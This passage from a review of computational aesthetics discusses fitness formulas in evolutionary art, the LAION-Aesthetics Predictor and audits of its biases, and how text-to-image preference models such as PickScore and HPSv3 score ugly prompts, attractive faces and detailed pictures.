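### Patching a formula

When a formula's highest-scoring pictures are dull, an obvious remedy is to add a second formula that penalizes dullness. Den Heijer (2012), in *Evolving Art using Measures for Symmetry, Compositional Balance and Liveliness*, began with a measure of left-right symmetry. A blank picture is perfectly symmetrical, so selecting for symmetry alone would produce many monotonous pictures. Den Heijer multiplied symmetry by "liveliness", which is the entropy of the pixel intensities. The product is 0 for a blank picture, which has no entropy, and low for random noise, which has high entropy but halves that don't match.

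The evolved pictures were varied, and all were perfectly or almost perfectly symmetrical. Den Heijer thought the symmetry sometimes made them look simplistic, so he tried a version that peaks at a symmetry of 0.8 and gives perfect symmetry a factor of only 0.61. The pictures evolved with this version were symmetrical from a distance but less so close up. He chose 0.8 after trying several values and did not check it with viewers, so it reflects one person's taste.

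Another patch worked less well. Den Heijer wanted pictures whose halves balance without mirroring each other, and measured balance by comparing the overall color and brightness of the two halves. Many of the results were symmetrical, probably because symmetry is the easiest way to make two halves match. He suggests adding a penalty for too much symmetry.

Researchers can also keep the measures separate instead of averaging them, which prevents one measure from outweighing the rest. One picture *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the search favors pictures that no other picture dominates. Den Heijer and Eiben tried three pairs of measures this way in *Evolving Art Using Multiple Aesthetic Measures* (2011). According to den Heijer, some pairs worked very well and others gave disappointing results. In his own experiments, a contrast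 measure that had produced large black areas when used alone gave lighter pictures when he combined it with measures of liveliness and symmetry.

### What people choose and what the formula finds

A formula might do better if it were matched to one person's taste. Ekárt, Sharma and Chalakov (2011), in *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, let four people evolve pictures by choosing two out of nine in each generation, and tracked four measures. The clearest trend was in a version of Machado and Cardoso's measure, which rose over the generations when computer scientists were choosing but showed no clear trend for graphic designers.

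These results show that a measure can rise steadily under one person's choices and not under another's, but four people are far too few to show that occupation was the reason. One picture that a computer scientist evolved scored practically 0 on the bell-curve measure, which runs from 0 to 1, while one that a graphic designer evolved scored 0.47.

In *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* (2012), Ekárt, Joó and colleagues followed this up in 498 sessions with 137 people. Each person evolved gray pictures for at least 25 generations, choosing two of 16 each time. The program then identified which two of the four measures best fitted that person's choices and evolved new pictures for those two measures without human input. After 16 generations, the person rated the best result from 1 to 5.

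Very few people were really satisfied. Many commented that the picture was nothing like what they had been trying to make.

Random noise was much of the explanation. One of the system's 16 basic ingredients was a picture of pure noise. Noise appeared in 40 of the pictures people had evolved but 320 times in the automatically evolved ones, and it dominated 64.5% of the automatic pictures that people disliked. Noise scored highest of the 16 ingredients on three of the four measures, though it tied with others on one of those three, and it scored fourth-highest on the remaining measure. On the bell-curve measure it scored 0.90, and no other ingredient scored above 0.41.

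Noise did so well on Ekárt and colleagues' version of Machado and Cardoso's measure because they divided how badly the picture compresses by how badly its expression compresses. Noise hardly compresses at all, but in this system its expression is a single symbol. It therefore counts as a complex picture with a very simple description, although a viewer sees only the speckle.

The users' choices had not revealed this. Ekárt and colleagues report that users followed their best-fitting pair of measures more than 79% of the time. Users could do that while ignoring every noisy picture, so the fit didn't show how the measures would behave on noise. This is a real example of the bent line from the first section of the report, with the bend in a region that users had avoided.

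The 79% is also less impressive than it sounds. A choice counted as following the pair unless one of the person's previous two picks dominated it. If the two measures were unrelated, a picture chosen at random would count about 61% of the time. The program had also picked the best of six pairs.

Ekárt and colleagues then removed the noise ingredient and ran 24 more sessions. One person did not like the result at all, five did not like it much, ten were neutral, seven somewhat liked it and one liked it a lot. Removing the noise got rid of the worst failures, but most people were still neutral or negative.

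### Learned judges in the same loop

The fitness function can also be a model that learned from examples. In 1994 Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem trained a neural network on pictures that people had found appealing and used it to choose which evolved pictures survived. Den Heijer calls this the first attempt to evolve art without a person judging the pictures, and reports that the three researchers were not satisfied with the results. Ross and colleagues say it is unclear whether the network had learned anything relevant to beauty.

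In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado, Romero and Manaris trained classifiers to tell two sets of images apart and used them to guide evolution. In each round, the search found pictures that the classifier labelled "external", meaning they did not belong with the system's own output. The researchers used this to keep the style changing, but it also shows how readily a search can find pictures that get the target label.

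A learned score can avoid the noise problem if its training data includes noise. In *Crafting Generative Art through Genetic Improvement*, Fredericks, Bobeldyk and Moore (2024) trained a neural network to separate abstract art from randomly generated noise, then added its score to five hand-written fitness functions. The network was most useful for filtering out noisy pictures, as its training would suggest. It did not make the pictures varied, because one drawing technique tended to take over the whole population even with all six fitness functions.

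Hall and Yaman (2024), in *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, used a much stronger aesthetic scorer and image generator. The scorer was NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), a model trained on a collection of more than 250,000 images rated by hobby photographers. The generator was a neural network trained on 81,444 artworks to produce art-like images. It made each picture from a list of 100 numbers, and evolution worked on these lists instead of on expressions.

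Over 25 generations, NIMA's score rose quickly and then levelled off. The pictures became blurrier and their shapes less distinct. A separate run started from the same pictures but used the average rating of five people as the fitness function instead of NIMA. Its results had sharper contours and more varied colors. Hall and Yaman then showed 31 other people ten pairs of pictures from each run, each consisting of an evolved picture and a random one from the generator.

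| Fitness function | How often viewers preferred the evolved picture |
|---|---|
| NIMA's score | 49% |
| Average rating of five people | 60% |

So the gain in NIMA's score brought no improvement that viewers could see. The 60% is modest but well beyond chance, which shows that better pictures could be found. NIMA also played some part in the run that produced the 60%, because Hall and Yaman used it in both runs to refine mutated pictures. When they tested this refinement separately on 20 pictures, viewers preferred the refined version 51% of the time. Results varied widely between pictures, with one refined version winning 77% of its comparisons and another 10%.

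Part of the reason may be that NIMA learned mostly from photographs, in which soft, out-of-focus areas are common and often attractive. A search could then raise an abstract painting's score by blurring it. Hall and Yaman did not test this explanation.

This failure was much milder than the noise Ekárt and colleagues got. Viewers liked the pictures optimized for NIMA about as much as the generator's random ones, which were already decent because the generator had learned to make images that look like art. A generator of this kind limits how bad a high-scoring picture can be, whereas an expression can produce almost any image, including speckle.

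The newest judges are multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 1.5, by then an old model, to guide the evolution of three-dimensional organic forms. They asked it which of two forms looked more like a named target, such as a chicken or a diatom (a microscopic alga with a glassy shell), or showed more promise of becoming one. A run of 200 generations, with eight comparisons in each, took about three hours and cost $24 on average.

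The goal of this experiment was resemblance, so it doesn't test whether the model can judge beauty. But abstract lumps did turn into upright shapes with red combs, or into round shells with a honeycomb surface, a kind of change that written formulas had not produced.

But the search also got stuck. Runs meant to produce a diatom often settled on spiky balls like sea urchins, which had the right symmetry and plenty of detail. Other runs settled on tight spirals like ammonites, which the generator draws easily and the model kept selecting, and never produced legs or heads. To add variety, Banarse and colleagues used a simple formula that favored forms with more visible parts to make two of the eight choices in every twentieth generation, but the search still got stuck.

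Gemini's judgments were also unstable. When Banarse and colleagues showed it more than two pictures at once, it tended to pick the earlier ones, so they used pairs. In a side experiment, they asked it to score 25 pictures from 0 to 1,000. One request might produce scores of up to 500, and an identical request might give almost every picture 0.

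## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: a score learned from ratings

The German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded LAION, a non-profit organization, in 2021 to make AI datasets and models freely available. Its LAION-5B collection links to 5.86 billion captioned pictures on the web, whose quality varies widely. In 2022 Schuhmann built a simple model to find the attractive ones, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which became widely used.

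### From a picture to a number

The predictor has two parts. The first is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which does the same for words. Training adjusted both encoders so that a picture's list was close to its own caption's list and far from the lists for other captions. A photograph of a foggy harbor therefore gets numbers close to those for the words "foggy harbor". The version Schuhmann used produces 768 numbers per picture. None of them stands for a named property such as symmetry, and OpenAI did not train CLIP to predict beauty.

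The second part turns those numbers into a score:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*x*₇₆₈

Each *x* is one of the picture's numbers, while *b* and the weights *w* are the same for every picture. To find the weights, the computer scores pictures that people have rated and compares the scores with the ratings. If a picture rated 7 gets a score of 5, the computer shifts the weights slightly to raise that picture's score. It repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pictures, without changing CLIP, until the average squared error stops falling.

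The result is still a formula with weights fitted to ratings, as Eysenck's was, but nobody can tell from the 768 weights what makes a picture score well.

*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the score as a prediction of how much people would say they like a picture, from 1 to 10. The first version learned from only 5,000 AI-generated pictures. The second, which most people use, learned from three datasets. The counts below come from an audit, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026).

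| Training set | Pictures | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs from online contests | Members of the contest site DPChallenge | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web pictures, collected to cover logos and lettering | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

For most pictures in the last two sets, the "average rating" is one person's opinion. The contest voters also used a different standard, judging how good a photograph was as an entry on a theme, such as chocolate or death. They tended to give lower marks to photographs on grim themes.

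Schuhmann tried several small networks and chose the linear formula because its ranking of LAION-5B pictures looked best to him, even though some alternatives had slightly lower errors. This brought one person's taste into the score, much as Birkhoff's checks on his own formula did. But the check was sensible, since a model can fit contest photographs slightly better and still rank web pictures worse.

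### A filter and a reward

Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pictures that have English captions and published subsets above various thresholds.

| Minimum score | Pictures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The scale nominally runs from 1 to 10, but very few pictures score above 6. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, was trained on the pictures that scored at least 5. Other researchers fine-tune generators on the subset that scored at least 6.5. Developers now disclose less about their training data, so it is unclear how many current generators depend on the predictor.

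The score's second use is as a reward. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) lists both uses and a third, picking the best of several generated candidates.

### Contest photographs and NIMA

Researchers were fitting small models to ready-made encoders before CLIP. Brachmann and Redies describe work by Dong and colleagues, who used features from a network trained to recognize objects to separate highly rated photographs from the rest.

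Much of this research uses ratings from AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin collected from DPChallenge in 2012. Talebi and Milanfar (2017) also used AVA to train NIMA, the scorer in Hall and Yaman's evolution experiment, to predict the full distribution of votes instead of only the average. Murray and colleagues had found that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. The LAION predictor outputs a single number, so it cannot distinguish a picture that divides raters from one that most of them find mediocre.

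### How well the scores match average ratings

*Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares many scores on five sets of rated photographs. The table gives each score's correlation with the average ratings. ArtiMuse is a recent predictor built on a multimodal language model, and NIQE is a hand-written formula from 2013.

| Score | AVA | PARA | Flickr-AES | AADB | TAD66K |
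|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtiMuse | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| LAION predictor | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| NIMA | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| NIQE | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

*Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017) gives a slightly higher figure, 0.66, for the best version of NIMA on AVA. All three learned scores were trained on AVA photographs, and all do worse on most of the other sets, which have different photographs and raters. Memorizing AVA can hardly explain the LAION predictor's weaker results there, because the predictor has fewer than 800 parameters and AVA has 255,530 photographs.

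On AVA, the LAION predictor accounts for 46% of the variation in average ratings, ArtiMuse for 68% and NIQE for under 2%. NIQE is a weak baseline, though, because it was designed to detect distortion.

*Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies, 2023) offers a fairer comparison. It computed 20 properties, including symmetry, complexity, self-similarity and several measures of color, for 500 pictures from each of 12 rated sets. No property had a correlation with the ratings stronger than 0.39 in any set, which is about the same as the LAION predictor's correlation in its worst set above. In AVA, only four properties had a statistically significant correlation. With 500 pictures, any correlation stronger than about 0.09 would be significant, so the other 16 properties were almost useless on their own. Most properties also had positive correlations in some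 sets and negative ones in others, so a formula built on one set could give higher scores to the lower-rated pictures in another.

Combining properties helps, but *The perceived beauty of art is not strongly calibrated to the statistical regularities of real-world scenes* found that measures of color and spatial structure together accounted for only 6–15% of the variation in beauty ratings of Western oil paintings.

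Bartho and colleagues also took features from an older object-recognition network, reduced them to 20 numbers, and found that these predicted ratings about as well as the 20 hand-written properties did. Learned scores probably get much of their advantage from using hundreds of features and fitting them to a great many ratings, rather than from neural networks being inherently better.

The encoder matters too. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (*The perceptual primacy of feeling*, 2025) fitted linear models to features from 180 networks to predict average ratings of beauty, pleasantness and arousal. The best features came from the same version of CLIP that Schuhmann used. Some of the variation in average ratings depends on who the raters were, and no model could explain it. Of the rest, CLIP's features explained 87%, while those of the best network trained only on pictures explained 73%. So CLIP's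 features contain most of what is needed to predict an average rating, at least for pictures like those the linear model was fitted to.

The LAION predictor does much worse with the same encoder, perhaps because of the ratings it learned from. The test pictures also differ. Conwell and colleagues used many that researchers had chosen to provoke strong reactions, good and bad. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) points out that most rating databases contain mainly attractive pictures. When nearly every picture is fairly good, their ratings vary little and correlations fall, even if the score would easily separate good pictures from awful ones.

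Even a perfect match with AVA would have limited value. Other researchers collected new ratings for about 4,100 AVA photographs, without the contest themes, and Bartho and colleagues found that the old and new averages correlated at only 0.49. A score that reproduced the contest results exactly would therefore correlate with the new ratings at only 0.49.

There is less evidence on generated pictures. *VIF-Bench* (2026) compares scores with people's ratings of the visual quality of 168 AI-generated images. The correlation was 0.50 for the LAION predictor and 0.57 for GPT-5, a general-purpose model that was simply asked to judge quality. With so few images, the difference could easily be due to chance.

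### Predicting one person's ratings

Since much of taste is private, we would expect individual ratings to be harder to predict than average ratings. Conwell and colleagues tested this with 72 object-recognition networks and the OASIS pictures. The networks' features predicted average beauty ratings with a mean correlation of 0.75. When the researchers fitted new weights to each person's ratings, the mean correlation fell to 0.43, and the correlations for individual people ranged from −0.08 to 0.67. People whose taste was close to the average were easier to predict.

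*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes an attempt to do better by interviewing people about their taste. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, and a language model interviewed them. The resulting system's predictions of their ratings for 45 new photographs were off by 0.55 points on average. A network fitted to each person's ratings without the interview was off by 0.56, so the interview added little overall, although it helped more with photographs that people rated 5.

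Both systems predicted the person's ratings better than the average rating of the other 29 participants did. They also did better than other participants who had studied the person's 255 earlier ratings and a summary of the interview, and better than the person's own second rating of the same photographs, given more than two weeks later.

Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. The last comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose each rating is a lasting preference plus a passing mood, and the moods have variance *v*. Two ratings of the same photograph then differ with variance 2*v*, because each includes a separate mood. A prediction equal to the lasting preference would differ from either rating with variance of only *v*. A model can therefore predict the first rating better than the second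 rating does, even if its estimate of the lasting preference is considerably worse than the person's own.

### What captions reveal about high-scoring pictures

Taylor and colleagues investigated which pictures the LAION predictor favors, since its fit to the ratings does not show this. They used three collections and mostly compared pictures that scored at least 6.5 with the rest.

The first collection was the 1.2 billion LAION pictures that scored at least 4.5, which they studied using web addresses and captions. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of this collection but 52% of the pictures scoring at least 6.5. Many of the sites whose share was larger among these higher-scoring pictures were places where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px.

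They compared how often each identity word appeared in the captions of high-scoring pictures with how often it would appear if word and score were unrelated. "Woman" and "women" were the most overrepresented of the terms they tested. They appeared in 15,706 captions, about 2.5% of the high-scoring subset. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 high-scoring captions, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "non-binary" in none. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians ranked higher on this measure than words for Jews and Muslims, and words for Asian and African people ranked higher than words for European and Latin American people.

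These differences in which captions pass the filter are real, but the predictor scores images without using their captions. Words for women might be overrepresented because pictures of women score higher, or because art prints and studio portraits score higher and their captions mention women more often. Ambiguous words are also a problem. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) were equally underrepresented, but "white" in a caption often describes a dress or a wall.

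Xu tested the effect of skin tone by lightening or darkening the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. The LAION score was highest near the original and fell slightly in both directions, by about 0.07 points. Changing the lightness of the rest of the picture had a similar effect. So for real photographs, the score fell mostly because the picture had been altered, and it depended very little on whether the skin was lighter or darker. On AI-generated faces, however, darker versions scored clearly higher, so a test using only those faces would have been misleading. Xu did not test gender or any of the other groups in the captions.

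### Museum objects and paintings

For the other two collections, Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on the pictures directly. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored at least 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. The Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scoring at least 6 |
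|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

No work from the last three departments reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from most of the world, though they add that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the reason. The table suggests that it is a large part. European sculpture and decorative art have almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, has the lowest median. Departments full of pots, statues and tools score badly wherever the objects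 come from. To measure a cultural bias separately, we would need to compare the same kind of art across cultures, such as Persian paintings with Italian ones.

The third collection avoids most of this problem because its 81,444 images, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, are mainly paintings, most of them by Western artists.

| WikiArt category | Images | Median score | Scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
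| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 |
| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |

Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city streets, had median scores of 7.09 and 6.94, and 376 of their 384 pictures scored at least 6.5. Picasso's median was 5.51, Warhol's 5.22 and Dalí's 5.17, and only one picture by these three reached 6.5. If all of Cortès's and Blanchard's pictures count as cityscapes, removing them cuts the share of cityscapes above 6.5 from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The two painters may therefore account for most of the apparent advantage of cityscapes at the top of the scale.

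Taylor and colleagues think the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism. That fits the low scores for abstract art, but Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median (5.89) than Realist ones (5.87), and Japanese woodblock prints don't look like photographs. Dalí's carefully detailed paintings of impossible scenes also scored badly. A preference for conventional pictures of recognizable places and people would fit these results better.

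How much this matters depends on the threshold. Abstract paintings have a median score just under 5, so probably a little less than half of them would pass the threshold of 5 used for the first Stable Diffusion, compared with a quarter of LAION's web pictures. At a threshold of 6, none of the 4,968 abstract paintings passes, whereas about 25 would if they passed at the same rate as the web pictures.

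### Whose taste is it?

Taylor and colleagues also reconstructed how Schuhmann made the predictor, using the announcement, the code, the datasets and an unlisted video found through LAION's chat server. The documentation for the set of AI-generated images warns that its raters were mostly Western AI enthusiasts with a taste for fantasy and the "nerdy". The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the set's ratings. For the contest photographs, Taylor and colleagues infer from the site's language and from who was online between 2002 and 2012 that the voters were mostly Western. LAION has acknowledged some of the limits. *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, by Thoukydidis and hlky, calls the training sets "limited" and announces a plan to collect more ratings. In January 2026, Taylor and colleagues wrote that LAION had still not released a replacement.

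They interpret their findings as three biases in the predictor, which they call the imperial, realist and male gazes. The evidence is strongest for the realist gaze, with the qualification above about photorealism. The museum scores are only weak evidence for the imperial gaze, because culture and type of object are so closely linked. The evidence for the male gaze comes from the caption counts. The WikiArt scores are some evidence against it, since nudes, the classic example of women painted for male viewers, were among the lowest-scoring genres.

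They also say that Schuhmann designed the predictor to suit one man's taste. That is true of the choice between candidate models, but the weights were learned from other people's ratings. The audit does not show that the scores misrepresent what those people liked, or what most people like. It did not survey viewers, many of whom may well prefer a Paris street in the rain to an abstract painting.

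The training data are a plausible cause of the pattern, since about 60% of the pictures were photographs. But CLIP could also be responsible, because it learned from web pictures and captions with their own biases. We can test this with the first version of the predictor, which also used CLIP but which Schuhmann trained only on AI-generated pictures. If the contest photographs caused the low scores for abstract art, the first version should give abstract art relatively higher scores.

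## How preference models score ugly, abstract and ordinary pictures

The LAION predictor scores a picture from the image alone. A preference model also uses the prompt, so a dark, blurry picture can in principle score well if the user requested one. Several recent studies have tested whether this happens.

### From choices to a score

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected people's choices through a web app and trained a model called PickScore on 583,747 of them. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and picked the better one or declared a tie. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had trained annotators rate each picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank four to nine pictures for each prompt. A ranking of four pictures contains six pairs, and the rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs.

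Later models used more data. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which uses a larger vision-and-language model and 1.17 million comparisons.

These models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952. If pictures A and B have scores *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ, the predicted chance that someone chooses A is

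P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

The formula predicts that 50% of people will choose a picture if its score equals the other's, 73% if it leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Training fits the scores to people's choices. If 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the best-fitting scores are 1.10 apart. If 75 of 100 also choose B over C, A leads C by 2.20, and the formula predicts that 90 of 100 people would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared them.

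The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two pictures' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every picture made from one prompt would leave the predictions for that prompt unchanged, so choices between pictures made from the same prompt don't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

The formula also can give the same scores whether people disagree strongly or share a mild preference. Suppose two-thirds of people always prefer a plain pattern and one-third always prefer an ornate one, much like the two groups in Güçlütürk and colleagues' study. The plain pattern then scores 0.69 higher. The difference would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the plain pattern two times out of three.

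Disagreement between people limits how accurate any of these models can be. ImageReward's annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, and the model agrees with them about as often. On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore scores 70.5% at predicting users' choices, while people who don't know what the user had in mind score 68.0%. Random guessing scores 56.8% there because ties earn partial credit.

Ma and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement among annotators. Before starting work, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Each pair was judged by 9 to 19 people, and the researchers used only pairs with very high agreement for training. This makes the data more consistent but discards the pairs that divide people.

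### Asking for an ugly picture

In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a prompt asks for something most people find unattractive. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and had a language model rewrite each to include two to four qualities that annotators normally mark down, such as bad lighting, blur or a gloomy mood. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite.

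Next, Guo and colleagues gave the preference models the unpretty prompt with both pictures and checked which picture scored higher. They had already used a large vision-and-language model to judge which picture fitted the prompt better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's.

The table shows their results beside Ma and colleagues' figures for how well the models predict people's choices. It includes the first version of HPS and another preference model, MPS. The two studies used different sizes of CLIP and may have used slightly different versions of HPSv2.

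| Model | Whose choices it learned from | Predicts people's choices (HPSv3's test set) | Favors the picture that fits the unpretty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None, only captions | 49% | 91% |
| PickScore | Users | 66% | 85% |
| HPS | Users | 64% | 84% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 59% | 76% |
| MPS | Annotators | 64% | 71% |
| HPSv2 | Annotators | 65% | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 77% | 38% |

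Other statistics in the paper imply that the uglier picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so the last column is close to the share of pairs in which each model scored that picture higher when the prompt asked for it. Random guessing would get 50%.

CLIP scored 91%, so these prompts aren't too hard for a model of this kind. PickScore and HPSv2 started as versions of CLIP, so their training on preferences is probably why they do worse. HPSv3 started from a different model, which makes the comparison with CLIP less informative, but that model is larger and newer and is unlikely to have understood the prompts less well than CLIP.

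The two models trained on users' choices did better than the four trained wholly or mostly on annotators' choices. This may be because people who typed a prompt care more about getting what they asked for than annotators judging a stranger's request. But there are only six models, and they also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

Of these models, HPSv3 is the best at predicting which pictures people choose and the worst at recognizing when a prompt asks for an unpretty one. This is possible because people in this experiment judged which picture fitted the prompt, not which one they would choose. If most people prefer a crisp street scene to a murky one whatever the prompt says, HPSv3 predicts their choices correctly but is a bad measure of whether a user got what they wanted. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that the models do what their developers intended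 and that the problem is the aim itself.

In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry version higher only 19% of the time, compared with 70% for HPSv2 and 96% for BLIP, another model trained on pictures and captions.

Some generators also failed to produce the unpretty pictures requested. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained to raise HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the unpretty prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. When the prompt asked for something unpretty, the HPSv3 score of DanceFlux's pictures fell by 1.1 on average, compared with 3.2 for Flux and 9.4 for Google's Nano Banana.

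But training on preferences doesn't always have this effect. For the unpretty prompts, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made prettier pictures than the original, but its success rate was not significantly lower. Flux Krea, which a company tuned to its own team's taste, followed these prompts better than Flux.

### Attractive faces

Most prompts for a portrait don't say how attractive the person should be. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether attractiveness affects judgments of picture quality. They told 47 people that they would see AI-generated faces, but half were real photographs. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some participants ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to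 100.

Mannering and colleagues compared the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging fidelity (*p* = 0.0018) or aesthetics (*p* = 0.0006), and the tendency was stronger for aesthetics (*p* = 0.028). These *p*-values don't measure how large the tendency was. People rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

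This could affect the public leaderboards that rank generators by visitors' choices between pairs of pictures. They convert these choices into Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Mannering and colleagues used their own data to simulate a leaderboard in which more attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

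In the reverse match, more attractive real faces led less attractive generated ones by only 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller (10 points on the rating scale instead of 34). The simulation shows that attractive faces could distort a leaderboard, but not how much they distort existing ones, where many prompts have nothing to do with faces.

Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same bias in the preference models. They edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, including hair color, chubbiness and attractiveness, which gave 16,000 pictures. Attractiveness correlated with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49) at least as strongly as any other attribute did. Its correlation with ImageReward's scores was only 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly. Attractiveness was not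 among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or the LAION predictor.

The result for ImageReward may be weaker because its instructions to annotators put less emphasis on personal taste. That would fit the difference between the two wordings in the experiment with people.

Editing a face to make it more attractive may also change other things, such as picture quality, so real photographs are a useful check. In two collections of real photographs, HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. In portraits from five generators, scored with the prompts that produced them, the correlations for the four most affected models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. Attractiveness therefore influences scores strongly when faces differ in little else, but only modestly when they differ in many ways.

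The bias is harder to excuse when it works against the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used the generator PixArt-α to make "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average attractiveness, as estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

### More detail than the prompt mentions

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that preference models wrongly give low scores to pictures with rich detail. They trace this to CLIP's training on captions. A caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, so anything extra makes the match looser. They approximate CLIP's score as

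shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture)

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information and a plain picture contains 40, 8 of them shared with the prompt. The score is 8/√(10 × 40), or 0.40. A richer picture with 90 units, 9 of them shared, scores 9/√(10 × 90), or 0.30, even though it covers more of the prompt. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is only a rough explanation.

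To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts, then generated pictures from both versions. CLIP's average score fell from 0.340 for the simple prompts to 0.326 for the expanded ones. The preference models' scores barely changed. ImageReward's average fell from 0.955 to 0.914 and PickScore's from 22.034 to 22.012. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these differences give the simple prompt's picture a 51% chance of being chosen with ImageReward and a 50.5% chance with PickScore.

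In another of their tests, the detailed picture scored higher than a picture from the original dataset that users had preferred in 75% of pairs for PickScore, 72% for HPSv2 and 58% for ImageReward. But newer generators had made the detailed pictures, so detail was not the only difference.

Both tests also assume that the detailed picture is better. Ba and colleagues ranked it first because of how they had made it, without asking people to compare the pictures. Some people would probably disagree with that ranking, since research on Berlyne's curve shows that many prefer simpler pictures. So the evidence shows that preference models can fail to reward extra detail, but not that they generally favor worse pictures.

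### Race, skin lightness and two kinds of audit

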